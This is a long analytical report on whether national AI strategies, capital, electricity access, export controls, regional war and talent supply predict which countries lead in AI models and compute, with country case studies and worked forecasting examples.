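The UK government launched its AI Sector Deal in April 2018 with a headline figure of £950 million. About £603 million of this was newly allocated, and up to £342 million came from existing budgets. The deal was part of a wider industrial strategy, which the government dropped in March 2021 along with the council set up to evaluate that strategy. After that, no independent body was responsible for checking whether the deal met its targets, most of which were still years away.

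The target for doctoral students seems to have been met. In 2019 the national research funder announced 16 AI training centres with room for about 1,000 students over five years, and it has since funded more centres. As with Japan's courses, the figure is for places only.

The UK reached its research spending target because of a change in measurement. In 2017 total UK spending on research and development appeared to be about 1.7% of GDP, and the goal was 2.4% by 2027. In 2022 the Office for National Statistics began to count research by small companies more fully, which raised the estimate for 2020 to about 2.9%. The change also raised the 2017 estimate, so spending was probably already above 2.4% when the government set the target.

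The United Kingdom remains one of the stronger countries after the United States and China. It was in the top five of both editions of Stanford's index, although it had only one notable model in 2025. Its leading position in research depends heavily on DeepMind, which three researchers founded in London in 2010 and Google bought in 2014. The sector deal came too late to account for DeepMind's founding and did not change its ownership.

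Finland's government began its AI programme, the first in the EU, in May 2017. With about 5.5 million people, the country could not outspend its rivals, so the programme concentrated on getting companies, public services and citizens to use AI. Its best-known result was Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the technology company Reaktor launched in 2018 to teach the basics to 1% of Finns. More than 1% enrolled, though far fewer finished.

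Finland has done well on the outcome its government chose, the use of AI by companies. In 2025 about 38% of Finnish companies with at least ten employees used AI, nearly double the EU average of 20%, according to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Finland ranked second in the EU, between Denmark and Sweden. All three countries were among the most digitally advanced in Europe before any of them had an AI strategy, so a forecaster in 2017 could have predicted a high place for Finland without reading its programme. The programme's claim to lead the world has no date or measure, so it cannot be scored.

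### Russia

President Vladimir Putin said in September 2017 that whoever led in AI would rule the world. In October 2019 he approved a national strategy, drafted under the lead of the state-controlled bank Sberbank, that aimed for leading positions in AI by 2030. The federal project that followed had a budget of about 30 billion roubles up to 2024, roughly $400 million at the time.

Russia was already far behind in AI when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. It had good mathematicians and two capable companies, Sberbank and the search company Yandex, but it was not in the top ten of the 2021 Stanford ranking that ISED reproduced. The war and the sanctions that followed removed much of what its AI strategy depended on.

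Russia's first loss was its direct supply of advanced chips. The United States and its allies banned exports of them to Russia, and Nvidia stopped its sales there within weeks. Russian buyers could still get some through intermediaries, but at higher prices and in smaller numbers. No Russian factory could make a substitute.

In December 2022 Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, told parliament that about 100,000 IT specialists, around 10% of the total, had gone abroad and not returned. The government had planned to increase the number of AI specialists, but the country lost many of the experienced engineers who would have trained or managed them.

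Third, Russia lost Yandex as an international company. Its Dutch parent sold the Russian business to local investors in 2024 for about $5.4 billion and kept several foreign units, which became the AI cloud company Nebius. Nebius now rents out Nvidia chips, some of them in a data centre in Finland that Yandex had built. Part of the capability that the Russian strategy was meant to develop therefore serves Western customers.

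In February 2024 Putin approved a revised strategy with firmer targets. One was to raise the capacity of Russia's supercomputers from 0.073 exaflops in 2022 to at least 1 exaflop in 2030. Even by the most generous conversion, 1 exaflop equals about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is less than 0.2% of Stanford HAI's figure for the world's total AI compute, so Russia could meet this target and still host only a small share.

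The sanctions also make it harder to judge the original strategy. A scorer marks the goal of leading positions as "behind", but that result cannot show whether the 2019 measures would have worked in peacetime. Russia's case shows that a government's other decisions can matter more than its AI plan. A forecaster in 2019 would not have expected the loss of Russia's chip supply based on its strategy, income or population.

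### The United States, and public against private money

In February 2019 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that launched the American AI Initiative. It told federal agencies to give AI priority in their research budgets, open more data and computing to researchers, help set technical standards and train workers. It included no new funding. Agencies were slow to show what they had done. Lawrence and colleagues checked whether 45 legal requirements, including those in this order, had been met, and could not confirm more than half of them.

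The United States still led all other countries in AI models, compute and investment. Stanford HAI estimates that private investors put 14 times as much into US AI companies in 2025 alone as federal agencies had awarded in AI contracts and grants over the previous twelve years. The federal awards averaged $1.7 billion a year.

The order's claim to continued American leadership scores 3 for ambition, and the United States did keep its lead. But Russia and Germany also score 3, so the ambition code does not distinguish them from the United States. Funded commitment was a worse predictor. Ranking countries by the new money in their strategies would have put the United States at the bottom, level with governments that had published only principles.

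Private money also exceeds public money in Europe, though by a smaller margin. The figures below cover different years and different kinds of spending, so they show only orders of magnitude.

| Place | Public money | Private money |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $20.4 billion in federal AI contracts and grants, 2013–2024 | $285.9 billion invested in AI companies in 2025 |
| EU | €4–5 billion in 2020 | €9–11 billion in 2020 |
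| Germany | €5 billion planned up to 2025 | About €11 billion planned for one data centre |
| France | €1.3 billion committed, 2018–2022 | Nearly €2 billion raised by start-ups in 2024 |

The size of the American lead depends on what counts as investment. Evas and colleagues counted research, software, equipment and some intangible assets, and found that the United States spent nearly twice as much as the EU in 2020. For venture capital, the ratio was almost seven to one in 2023. The ratios differ partly because they cover different years, but also because venture capital goes mainly to companies that hope to lead a market, while ordinary spending on software and staff occurs across the economy.

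American public money mattered too. Federal agencies paid for much of the university research behind modern AI, over decades and mostly under other names, and the $20.4 billion does not include what they spent before 2013. The government also acted on AI through policies outside its AI strategy, such as subsidies for chip factories and limits on chip exports. A government can therefore do a great deal about AI even if its strategy document is thin.

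European governments have responded to the gap with much larger targets that rely mostly on private investors. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, and it has since added another €100 billion. In *From frameworks to factories* (2026), the European policy group Open Future asks whether anyone can verify such investment claims. The trouble with the 2018 target suggests that nobody can unless the Commission first publishes which kinds of spending count.

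## Capital, electricity and access to chips as predictors

Private investors put far more money into AI than governments do, so capital is an obvious structural factor to test. It was less obvious in 2017, when researchers could train a leading model cheaply.

### From capital to compute to frontier models

Companies spend capital on chips, buildings and power connections to get compute. Developers then use this compute to train frontier models.

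Training a leading AI model cost little in 2017. That year, Google's paper "Attention Is All You Need" introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The largest version was trained on eight chips for three and a half days. Many universities could have paid for that, so a forecaster had good reason to rank countries by their researchers and treat capital as secondary.

In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a language model's errors decrease in a smooth curve as its developers add parameters, data and computing power. Developers could then estimate how much a larger training run would improve a model before they paid for it, which gave investors a reason to fund much larger runs. Training a frontier model now takes tens of thousands of AI chips, according to Epoch AI.

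National AI strategies would not have led a forecaster to High-Flyer, the hedge fund that bought chips early and out of which the Chinese developer DeepSeek grew. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that the fund began with one AI chip and had 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. The fund also spent about $180 million on two data centres, when only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many chips.

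A country's general wealth is a poor guide to how much it spends on AI compute. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, puts the combined value of Europe's listed companies at about $18 trillion. Yet the EU hosts less than 5% of the world's AI compute. The paper forecasts that the largest US technology companies will spend about $670 billion on AI data centres in 2026, around 2% of US GDP and mostly from their own profits. AI spending seems to depend on whether a country has companies that earn enough from software and cloud services to buy chips on that scale.

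A forecaster in 2019 could have read those profits in annual reports. Ranking countries by them would have correctly put the United States first and China second in both models and compute. But the persistence baseline would have given the same answer, because both countries already led. Capital probably improves on that baseline more for lower-ranked countries. For example, a forecaster using it would not have expected frontier models from Germany, a rich country with no internet company of that size.

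Capital also crosses borders. An American company can build data centers in Finland or Malaysia, so its profits predict who owns compute better than they predict where it is located. Forecasting location requires knowing what makes one site more attractive than another.

### The same data centre in ten countries

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the value of one standard data centre in each of ten countries: Germany, France, Finland, the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Australia. The data centre draws 100 megawatts, runs Nvidia's GB200 chips and earns money for twelve years. It is large, but about a tenth the size of the biggest AI sites of early 2026.

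The calculation assumes that in every country the owner initially rents out the chips at $10 an hour, keeps them in use 70% of the time and replaces them every four years. It discounts future income by 6% a year, after inflation. Construction costs, electricity prices, taxes and time to power (the time from a data centre's approval to its first running chips) vary by country.

Each country's estimate is the average of two model runs. In one, the owner waits for a grid connection, and in the other, it runs on-site gas generators until the connection is ready. For the United States, the estimates were 30 months with the grid alone and 18 with generators, for an average of 24. The average was 22 months for the United Arab Emirates, 34 for the United Kingdom, 40 for South Korea and 42 for Germany.

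On these assumptions, the American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. The table shows how much value it would lose from each change on its own.

| Change | Loss ($ million) |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | 877 |
| One-year delay | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Six-month delay | 353 |
| State tax breaks end | 338 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |
| Hot climate instead of a cool one | 60 |

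Delay is expensive because the data centre would earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and a late start pushes all of that income back. A simple calculation comes close to the model's figure. If the whole $10 billion arrives a year later at a discount rate of 6%, the loss is:

$10 billion × (1 − 1 / 1.06) ≈ $566 million

The result therefore depends heavily on the 6% discount rate, which suits the largest technology companies because they can raise money cheaply. A smaller company that discounts at 10% would lose about 9% of the value for each year of delay. Neither calculation includes what a developer might gain by having a stronger model before its competitors do.

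Electricity prices matter less than many officials assume. Power costs under 5% of revenue in the model's American case. Chips and other computing equipment, which sell for similar prices everywhere, make up 70–80% of the cost of building a data centre, and land makes up about 1%.

The Emirates came first, with a value 3.5% above that of the United States, and Germany came last. The middle of the ranking is less stable. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If Indian projects were a year faster, India would rise from fifth to second.

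The model's weakest assumption is that revenue is the same everywhere. A 5% rise in revenue would add about 8.5% to the value of the data centre, more than twice the Emirates' lead. The researchers found that cloud prices for an older generation of chips were within 10% of each other in most countries, but 23% higher in South Korea. Higher prices there may therefore make up for some of the wait. The timelines are also rough. The researchers have moderate-to-high confidence in the American figure and less in the others, several of which rest mainly on a few projects.

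The model compares the value of different sites but does not forecast how much companies will build. The Emirates rank first, but the United States hosts far more compute because its companies have the money and the customers. A forecaster should use capital to estimate how much compute companies will buy and time to power to estimate where they will put it.

### The United States and Germany

The gap between the United States and Germany is 18 months (42 − 24). An 18-month delay costs $877 million, or about 8.8% of the value of the American data centre.

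Germany would find it hard to make up that loss with subsidies. If doubling the electricity price costs $441 million, the whole bill must be about $441 million, so free electricity would recover only half the loss. Tax breaks as generous as those of American states would add $338 million, bringing the total to $779 million, still almost $100 million short. This calculation uses American costs. German electricity costs more, so free power would be worth more there, but the data centre would also start from a lower value.

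A forecast based on how much electricity each country generates would have been wrong in a different way. In 2023 China generated about 9,500 terawatt-hours, the United States 4,300, India 1,900 and the six Gulf monarchies together just over 800. That ranking puts China first and India far ahead of the Emirates, but the United States has by far the most AI compute, and the Emirates are a better site for it than India. Generation limits how much AI compute a country can host, but few countries are near that limit. The 5-gigawatt campus planned in Abu Dhabi would use about 44 terawatt-hours a year if it ran constantly, or 5% of what the Gulf monarchies generate.

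Companies still build data centers in countries where getting power takes a long time if they have other reasons to be there. The Schwarz Group, a German retailer, did not need to compare Brandenburg with Texas before choosing a site in Lübbenau. Privacy laws that keep data inside a country also give companies a reason to build there. Time to power should therefore be a better predictor for American cloud companies, which can choose among many countries, than for companies that serve one market.

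### How much of the delay is a policy choice

Time to power looks like a structural factor because grids change slowly and ministers cannot quickly remove the delays. South Korea's transmission line from the east coast to Seoul is eight years behind its original completion date of 2019, and buyers in North America wait more than two years on average for a large transformer.

Other delays come from rules that governments can change. On-site gas generators save American developers about a year, but only where the state allows them. In January 2025, the operator of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, applied to run ten gas turbines, and the state regulator approved them in 11 days. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think American timelines would look more like Germany's if developers could not avoid the grid queue this way.

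Texas connects new power plants before it has finished upgrading the transmission lines and cuts their output when the lines are full. Projects there wait two to three years to connect, compared with five to seven elsewhere in the United States. Britain introduced a similar rule in 2010 and cut the average wait by five years, but it pays power plants at least £1 billion a year for output it tells them to withhold. In the Emirates, officials can tell state-owned utilities to put AI projects first.

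Announcing a data centre programme doesn't necessarily speed up construction. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its plan for AI "gigafactories", large computing sites with around 100,000 chips each. In the same month the first Nvidia chips arrived in Abilene, Texas, and by December about 100,000 were running there. A year later, construction of the gigafactories had not begun.

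Long queues for grid connections can also result from a region's success in attracting data centres. Developers wait up to seven years in Northern Virginia, one of the main data centre regions in the United States, because so many want to build there. Germany's existing cloud data centres have likewise used up grid capacity around Frankfurt. A forecaster who treats every long queue as a cause of low compute would therefore underestimate some of the places that already have the most.

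The practical way to separate structure from policy is to measure time to power, the wait for a data centre's electricity supply, on the day a strategy is published. That wait counts as structural because the government inherited it. Any later change counts as policy, but the strategy gets credit only if it contained the measure that caused the change. Most strategies from 2017–2020 would get none, since they paid little attention to computing power, and energy ministries, regulators and states set the rules on grid connections and gas turbines.

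This definition is hard to use in tests of old forecasts because the Carnegie timelines come mostly from projects of the past few years and were not available in 2019. A fair test needs an older substitute, such as the average time it took to connect a large factory to the grid.

### Export controls: when money cannot buy chips

In the Carnegie model, a company with money and electricity can get chips. This is true in the ten countries the model covers, though the Emirates need American licences. It is not true in China, because advanced AI chips depend on several chokepoints, which are steps that one or a few suppliers control and others cannot soon replace. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines that TSMC uses.

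The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. China has more than enough land and electricity for data centres, but its supply of chips still does not match that of the United States, even though its government has put more than $150 billion into the chip industry since 2014. King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* also describes a new state venture fund of about $138 billion.

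Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026. Each is much weaker than Nvidia's current chips, so together they would provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4% of the 23 million H100 equivalents expected from Nvidia. Huawei is mainly short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. If it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smuggling added ten times as much memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

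Smuggling makes up part of the difference. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first started with the almost 300,000 H100-equivalents reported in indictments and the press as having left legal supply chains, then corrected for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market for restricted chips by their typical sales, which gave a median of about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, the figure used earlier to adjust China's share, and it equals roughly a third of all the AI compute in China.

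The weakest assumption is the share of smuggling that journalists and police detect, which Epoch AI put between 10% and 80%. Trade statistics offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's compute at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, including rented Western cloud services. On November 19, 2026, the United States introduced a rule that limits these rentals. According to BIS (2026), the US export-control agency, the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits on chip shipments.

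*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a US rule on remote access to advanced chips. Anyone supplying these chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure used in US export rules. That is roughly 750 H100s, far fewer than a frontier training run needs. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

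The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer's parent company has its headquarters in the United States. Malaysia's growth as a data centre location therefore now depends partly on which companies are building there. Microsoft and Google can continue under a reporting requirement, while Malaysian and Singaporean operators need US licences.

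A forecaster can adjust for export controls by making two estimates for each country and using the lower one. The first is the compute that companies could pay for and power, and the second is the number of chips they can get. For China in 2026, the second estimate starts with Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents. If smuggling continues at Epoch AI's estimate for 2025, it adds about 480,000:

880,000 + 480,000 = 1.36 million H100-equivalents

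This is about 6% of Nvidia's output. Other Chinese chip designers and legal imports would add to it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, another law firm's summary, reports that since January 2026 US officials have considered sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, rather than expecting to refuse them. Even if these sources doubled the total, China would get only about 12% as much compute as Nvidia makes, so its limit is chips, not electricity.

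Forecasts that start from power capacity need a similar correction. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* notes that China has about 11.5% of the world's AI compute measured in gigawatts but about 5% in H100-equivalents, because its chips do less work per unit of electricity. Converting Chinese gigawatts into compute at the world average would therefore give more than twice the true figure.

For countries that need licences, the forecaster can assign a probability to getting them. Suppose companies plan to install chips equal to 200,000 H100s in Sudria, the larger hypothetical country, and Sudria joins the list of countries needing licences. American companies will install 60% of the chips and local operators the rest. If the local operators have an even chance of getting licences, the expected total is 120,000 + 0.5 × 80,000 = 160,000. The outcome will probably be nearer 120,000 or 200,000 than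 160,000, so the forecaster should report those two figures.

Forecasts based on access to chips need a date because US policy has changed often. In April 2025 the US government restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and in July it lifted the restriction. China's government then limited imports of the chip. A forecaster in 2019 could not have predicted these steps, but the United States had already put Huawei on a trade blacklist that year, so the forecaster could have justified including relations with Washington as a structural factor. Doing so would have lowered the forecasts for China and Russia, but not for Malaysia.

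### War and the Gulf projects

The Carnegie ranking, which puts the Emirates first, reflects conditions before the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Iran's military also threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in Abu Dhabi. The fighting disrupted the ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, which handle imports of building materials.

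Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested two scenarios. They describe the results as highly uncertain, because good data on the effects of the war were scarce.

| Scenario | Delay | Rise in building costs, excluding computing equipment | Yearly war insurance, share of capital cost | Value compared with the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No war | None | None | None | 3.5% higher |
| Short war | 6 months | 10% | 0.5% | 1.7% lower |
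| Long war | 1 year | 20% | 1% | 7.8% lower |

In the long-war scenario, the Emirates fall to sixth place and the value drops by about 11 percentage points. If a one-year delay reduces the value by the same share as in the United States, it would explain only about half of that drop. The rest must come mainly from insurance and building costs, so delay is no longer the overwhelming factor in wartime.

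The assumed cost of insurance may be too low. By one cited estimate, the price of cover in the Gulf rose to $5 million per $100 million insured after the fighting began, five times the rate in the long-war scenario. That price may have been a temporary peak, and owners may not insure the full cost of a data centre, but insurers were also offering less cover.

A forecaster can turn the scenarios into one estimate by weighting them. With a 50% chance of no further effect, 30% of the short-war result and 20% of the long-war result, the Emirates' expected advantage is:

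0.5 × 3.5 + 0.3 × (−1.7) + 0.2 × (−7.8) ≈ −0.3%

With these illustrative weights, the Emirates' lead was so small that an even chance of serious disruption is enough to put the United States first. The discount should apply to planned data centres, because war affects decisions about new sites more than the number of chips already running, unless missiles or drones hit existing sites.

Much of the planned growth outside the leading regions is in the Gulf. Europe 2031 lists announced projects of a gigawatt or more in six countries outside the United States, China and Europe, totaling almost 24 gigawatts. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia account for 8.5 gigawatts, more than a third. A single regional conflict could disrupt much of the total, a risk that forecasters would miss if they took the announcements at face value.

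The war can also affect compute in countries far from the fighting. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the global buildout but could disrupt Gulf investment in AI. An Emirati state-backed fund is a partner in a French data centre project worth more than $30 billion, so a shortage of money in Abu Dhabi could delay that project. A forecaster can allow for this by recording who pays for each large project as well as where it is.

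## Talent and demographics as predictors

A company with money and chips still needs people who can train a model, so the number of AI researchers is an obvious predictor alongside capital and electricity. Many governments relied on this factor in 2017–2020, and their strategies included many targets for training people in AI.

### People trained, people employed and people moving

A country can rank high or low in AI talent depending on whether the measure is how many researchers it trains, how many it employs, or how many it gains or loses through migration.

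The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) found that China produces more AI-relevant graduates than the United States at both bachelor's and doctoral level, while India does so only at bachelor's level. In the United States, non-citizens earn nearly half of the AI-relevant doctorates. The Economist traced almost 4,000 researchers who wrote 600 randomly chosen papers from the 2025 edition of NeurIPS, the largest academic AI conference. Half had started their studies in China, up from 29% in 2019, while the share who had started in the United States fell from 20% to 12%.

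Sources differ on which country employs the most AI talent. Stanford HAI uses data from the company Zeki, which identifies people by their published research, datasets and models, but the data leave out China. Among the countries covered, it reports that the United States had the most AI authors and inventors in 2025, with 220,520, more than four times as many as India, which was second. The Economist's *China's lead in the battle for AI talent* reports that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined.

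Small, rich countries have the most AI authors and inventors per capita. Switzerland has 110.5 per 100,000 people and Singapore 109.5, compared with 76 in Canada, 65 in the United States and 50 in the United Kingdom.

The best-known migration figure is Stanford HAI's finding that the number of researchers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017. The underlying data seem to measure net flow (arrivals minus departures), so some of the fall may come from more researchers leaving. Net flow into the United States peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025. The 2025 values for individual countries are all whole numbers divided by twelve, so they are almost certainly monthly averages. If so, the United States had a net gain of about 312 researchers in 2025.

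The drop is steep but small relative to the workforce. The United States now gains about 3,600 fewer researchers a year than at the 2022 peak, or 1.6% of the researchers already there. Over five years, that shortfall would add up to about 8% of the current workforce. The latest fall may also be exaggerated, because Zeki can detect a move only after the researcher publishes from the new address.

Researchers who have settled in the United States mostly stay. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at US institutions and had papers at NeurIPS in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had left for China and three had gone elsewhere. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (2025) estimates that, across all the sciences, about 25% of US-trained scientists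 leave within 15 years of graduating.

### Testing talent against notable models

The table lists the talent figures from Stanford HAI and The Economist alongside each country's notable models. The last column shows how many models a country would have released if it had produced as many per researcher as the United States.

| Country | AI authors and inventors, 2025 | Net moves in 2025 | Lead authors at NeurIPS 2025 | Notable models, 2025 | Models at the US rate |
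|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | +312 | 1,810 | 50 | 50 |
| China | Not covered | Not covered | 2,152 | 30 | – |
| India | 50,460 | −203 | 28 | No entry | 11 |
| Germany | 48,520 | −29 | 210 | 0 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 34,370 | +62 | 230 | 1 | 8 |
| Canada | 31,450 | −85 | 140 | 1 | 7 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | +3 | 129 | 0 | 2 |
| Singapore | 6,610 | −31 | 157 | No entry | 1 |
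| Japan | 6,280 | 0 | 76 | No entry | 1 |
| South Korea | 5,960 | −21 | 244 | 5 | 1 |

Canada and the United Kingdom each released one notable model. At the American rate of models per researcher, each would have released seven or eight. Switzerland's shortfall is much smaller. It has the most researchers per person in the world but fewer than 10,000 in total, so at the American rate it would have released about two models.

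The number of researchers in a country somewhat predicts whether it has any notable models. Four of the six countries with the most researchers in Zeki's data had at least one in 2025, compared with only South Korea among the other 15. Researchers per person was a worse predictor, since Canada was the only one of the top six countries by that measure to have a model.

The quality of research seems to matter more than the number of researchers. Across Zeki's 21 countries, the rank correlation between total researchers and notable models is about 0.4, counting countries without an entry as zero. The correlation between lead authors at NeurIPS and notable models is about 0.7. India and South Korea account for much of the difference, since India has more than eight times as many researchers as South Korea but only about a ninth as many lead authors. Both correlations are rough because 16 of the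 21 countries tie at zero. They also don't show whether talent predicts later models, because the data on researchers and models are from the same year.

Testing whether talent predicts AI output requires talent data that predates the output. Sheehan and Zhuang report each region's share of the 675 authors in the 2019 NeurIPS sample, which can be compared with its share of notable models six years later.

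| Region | Authors with first degrees from there, 2019 | Authors working there, 2019 | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 20% | 59% | 53% |
| China | 29% | 11% | 32% |
| Europe | 17% | 10% | 2% |

The share of researchers working in each region ranked the top two regions correctly, but so did the persistence baseline. The researcher shares also put China barely ahead of Europe. The training figures would have shown a forecaster that China had much more room to grow than its 11% suggested, but they also put Europe almost level with the United States. Training therefore made growth possible in both China and Europe, but only China achieved it.

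### Researchers go where the compute and salaries are

Companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and universities working alone produced one. Few universities can afford the chips and salaries needed to train a frontier model, so researchers who want to work on one usually have to join a company. The country that educated a researcher may be credited with their papers while the model is built in another country.

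Careers in the United States fit this explanation. Of the 87 researchers who stayed, 41 now work for companies, and many of them moved from universities after 2019. More than half of those 41 work for one of seven very large technology companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia.

Canada has also trained AI researchers who left for the United States. Research Money's *More Canadian-educated entrepreneurs leaving for the U.S* quotes an observer noting that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all had founders or early scientists trained in Canada. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, studied under Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto. Canada adopted its 2017 AI strategy because it feared losing such people. According to The Logic's *Canada may be losing ground in AI research race, analysis suggests*, technology and academic leaders lobbied the government that year for money to keep them.

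Canada had 3% of the world's top AI researchers in 2022, not far above its share of AI venture capital, which is less than 2%. *The Rise of the Canadian Venture Scientist* (Marceau, Létourneau and colleagues), a paper by the Montreal institute Mila and the consultancy Bain, compares the same venture capital share with 10% of top researchers, a figure from 2019. Both of the paper's figures are widely quoted, and together they can make the gap look larger than it is.

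The paper has stronger evidence on where companies are based. In 2024, two-thirds of Canadian-led start-ups that had raised more than $1 million had their headquarters abroad.

Canada's general AI workforce grew while its elite share shrank. CIFAR (2024) reports that the number of AI professionals rose 29% between 2022 and 2023. That growth is a better predictor of how many companies will be able to use AI than of whether Canada will gain ground in frontier models.

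Governments can pay to bring researchers back. *Canada recruits dozens of foreign scientists, researchers, poaching many from U.S* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that Canadian universities announced 64 recruits from abroad in August 2026, many of them from US institutions such as Harvard and MIT. The federal government is paying C$504 million over eight years, or about C$1 million a year for each recruit. The programme covers all fields, while Canada's net loss in AI alone was about 85 people in 2025.

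Zeki's data show a net gain of 62 researchers for the United Kingdom in 2025 and of three for Switzerland, so emigration does not explain their results. Foreign ownership of employers explains much of the British result. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but Britain had only one notable model in a year when Google had 12, so Epoch AI's list apparently counts most of DeepMind's work as American. The country count therefore understates British researchers' contribution to frontier models.

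Switzerland has strong universities and large foreign research offices, but no domestic technology company that spends on the scale of Google or Alibaba. Its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released an open language model called Apertus in 2025, but it was not included in the notable list.

South Korea, by contrast, has fewer researchers than Switzerland in Zeki's data, but LG and other large companies could pay for chips, and the country released five notable models. A forecaster can therefore apply the previous section's rule for chip supply by estimating how many leading models a country's researchers could build and how many its companies could pay for, then using the lower number. For Canada and Germany, the lower number is how many models their companies could pay for.

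### China's home-trained researchers

China seems to be an exception, because its developers built leading open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) with researchers who mostly never worked abroad. In a study for the Hoover Institution (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart examined the 356 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's seven main papers. Of the 271 whose career records they found, 145 (53.5%) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions.

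Foreign training still mattered. The 80 authors who had a US affiliation at some point were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations, and most of them are now in China. Only ten of the 31 people who appear on all seven papers have had purely Chinese careers. The Economist, by contrast, reports that no core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model held a foreign degree. Both findings can be true because a researcher can spend a year at an American university without taking a degree there.

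Other Chinese developers relied more on returning researchers. Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI in 2023, studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing and then took a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. Only ten of the 100 people in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample left the United States, but Yang was one of them, and his company makes the Kimi models, which many American start-ups now use.

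China's success fits the explanation based on compute and salaries better than it first appears. Sheehan and Zhuang write that researchers in China had few chances to work at the frontier five or ten years ago. Since then, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others have bought chips and hired researchers. About a third of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from China worked in China in 2019, 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025. Pay has also risen. One state programme for returning researchers offers more than 700,000 yuan a year (about $100,000), plus research grants and help with housing.

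Talent probably helped create China's AI industry, and the industry probably helped keep talent in the country, though the two effects are hard to separate. In 2019, a forecaster could have seen the supply of talent in graduate numbers and the industry's ability to keep it in the profits of Chinese internet companies. Europe also had many graduates, but no comparable internet companies.

Talent may also explain how China produces so many notable models with relatively little compute. It has received about 10% of the AI compute added since 2022 but released nearly a third of the notable models of 2025. This comparison somewhat overstates China's performance because it counts every model equally and, according to Stanford HAI, American models still use more computing power. But many countries could not have produced 30 notable models with the same share of new compute.

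Conference papers probably overstate China's lead in AI researchers. The Economist warns that Chinese academics need such papers for promotion, while many of the best American researchers work at companies that publish little. The count also depends on whether Hong Kong is included. At another leading conference in 2026, authors in the United States accounted for about 32% of the papers, and adding Hong Kong's 7.7% to mainland China's share would have put China above half, according to The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). The Economist projects that top researchers based in China could outnumber those in the United States by two to one by 2028. That projection assumes the past decade's trend will continue, which is a weak assumption when visa rules and research budgets are changing every year.

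### Talent, data centres and everyday use

The number of AI researchers in a country is a poor predictor of where companies put AI compute. A data centre needs electricians, land and a grid connection, and its users can be on another continent. The United Arab Emirates has about 3,100 AI authors and inventors, half as many as Japan, but plans one of the largest AI campuses outside the United States.

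The number of AI researchers per capita is a poor predictor of how many people use AI. South Korea has about 12 AI researchers per 100,000 people and the United States has 65, but South Korea has the higher adoption rate. The United Arab Emirates has 28 per 100,000 and the highest adoption rate in the world. Most people use AI built in another country, so having AI developers at home makes little difference to adoption.

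### Why ageing countries buy more robots

Demography is the slowest-changing structural factor and the easiest to predict, because almost everyone who will be working in 2040 has already been born. A link between ageing and automation would therefore be useful to forecasters, and there is good evidence that ageing countries adopt more industrial robots.

The argument is that younger and middle-aged workers do most manual factory jobs, while older workers move towards services and support. As a population ages, factory workers become scarce and their wages rise, which makes machines the cheaper choice and gives engineers more reason to invent them.

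Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, tested this on 60 countries. They measured ageing as the change between 1990 and 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55, using United Nations projections for the later years. They then compared it with the growth in industrial robots per thousand industrial workers from 1993 to 2014:

yearly growth in robots = β × ageing + controls

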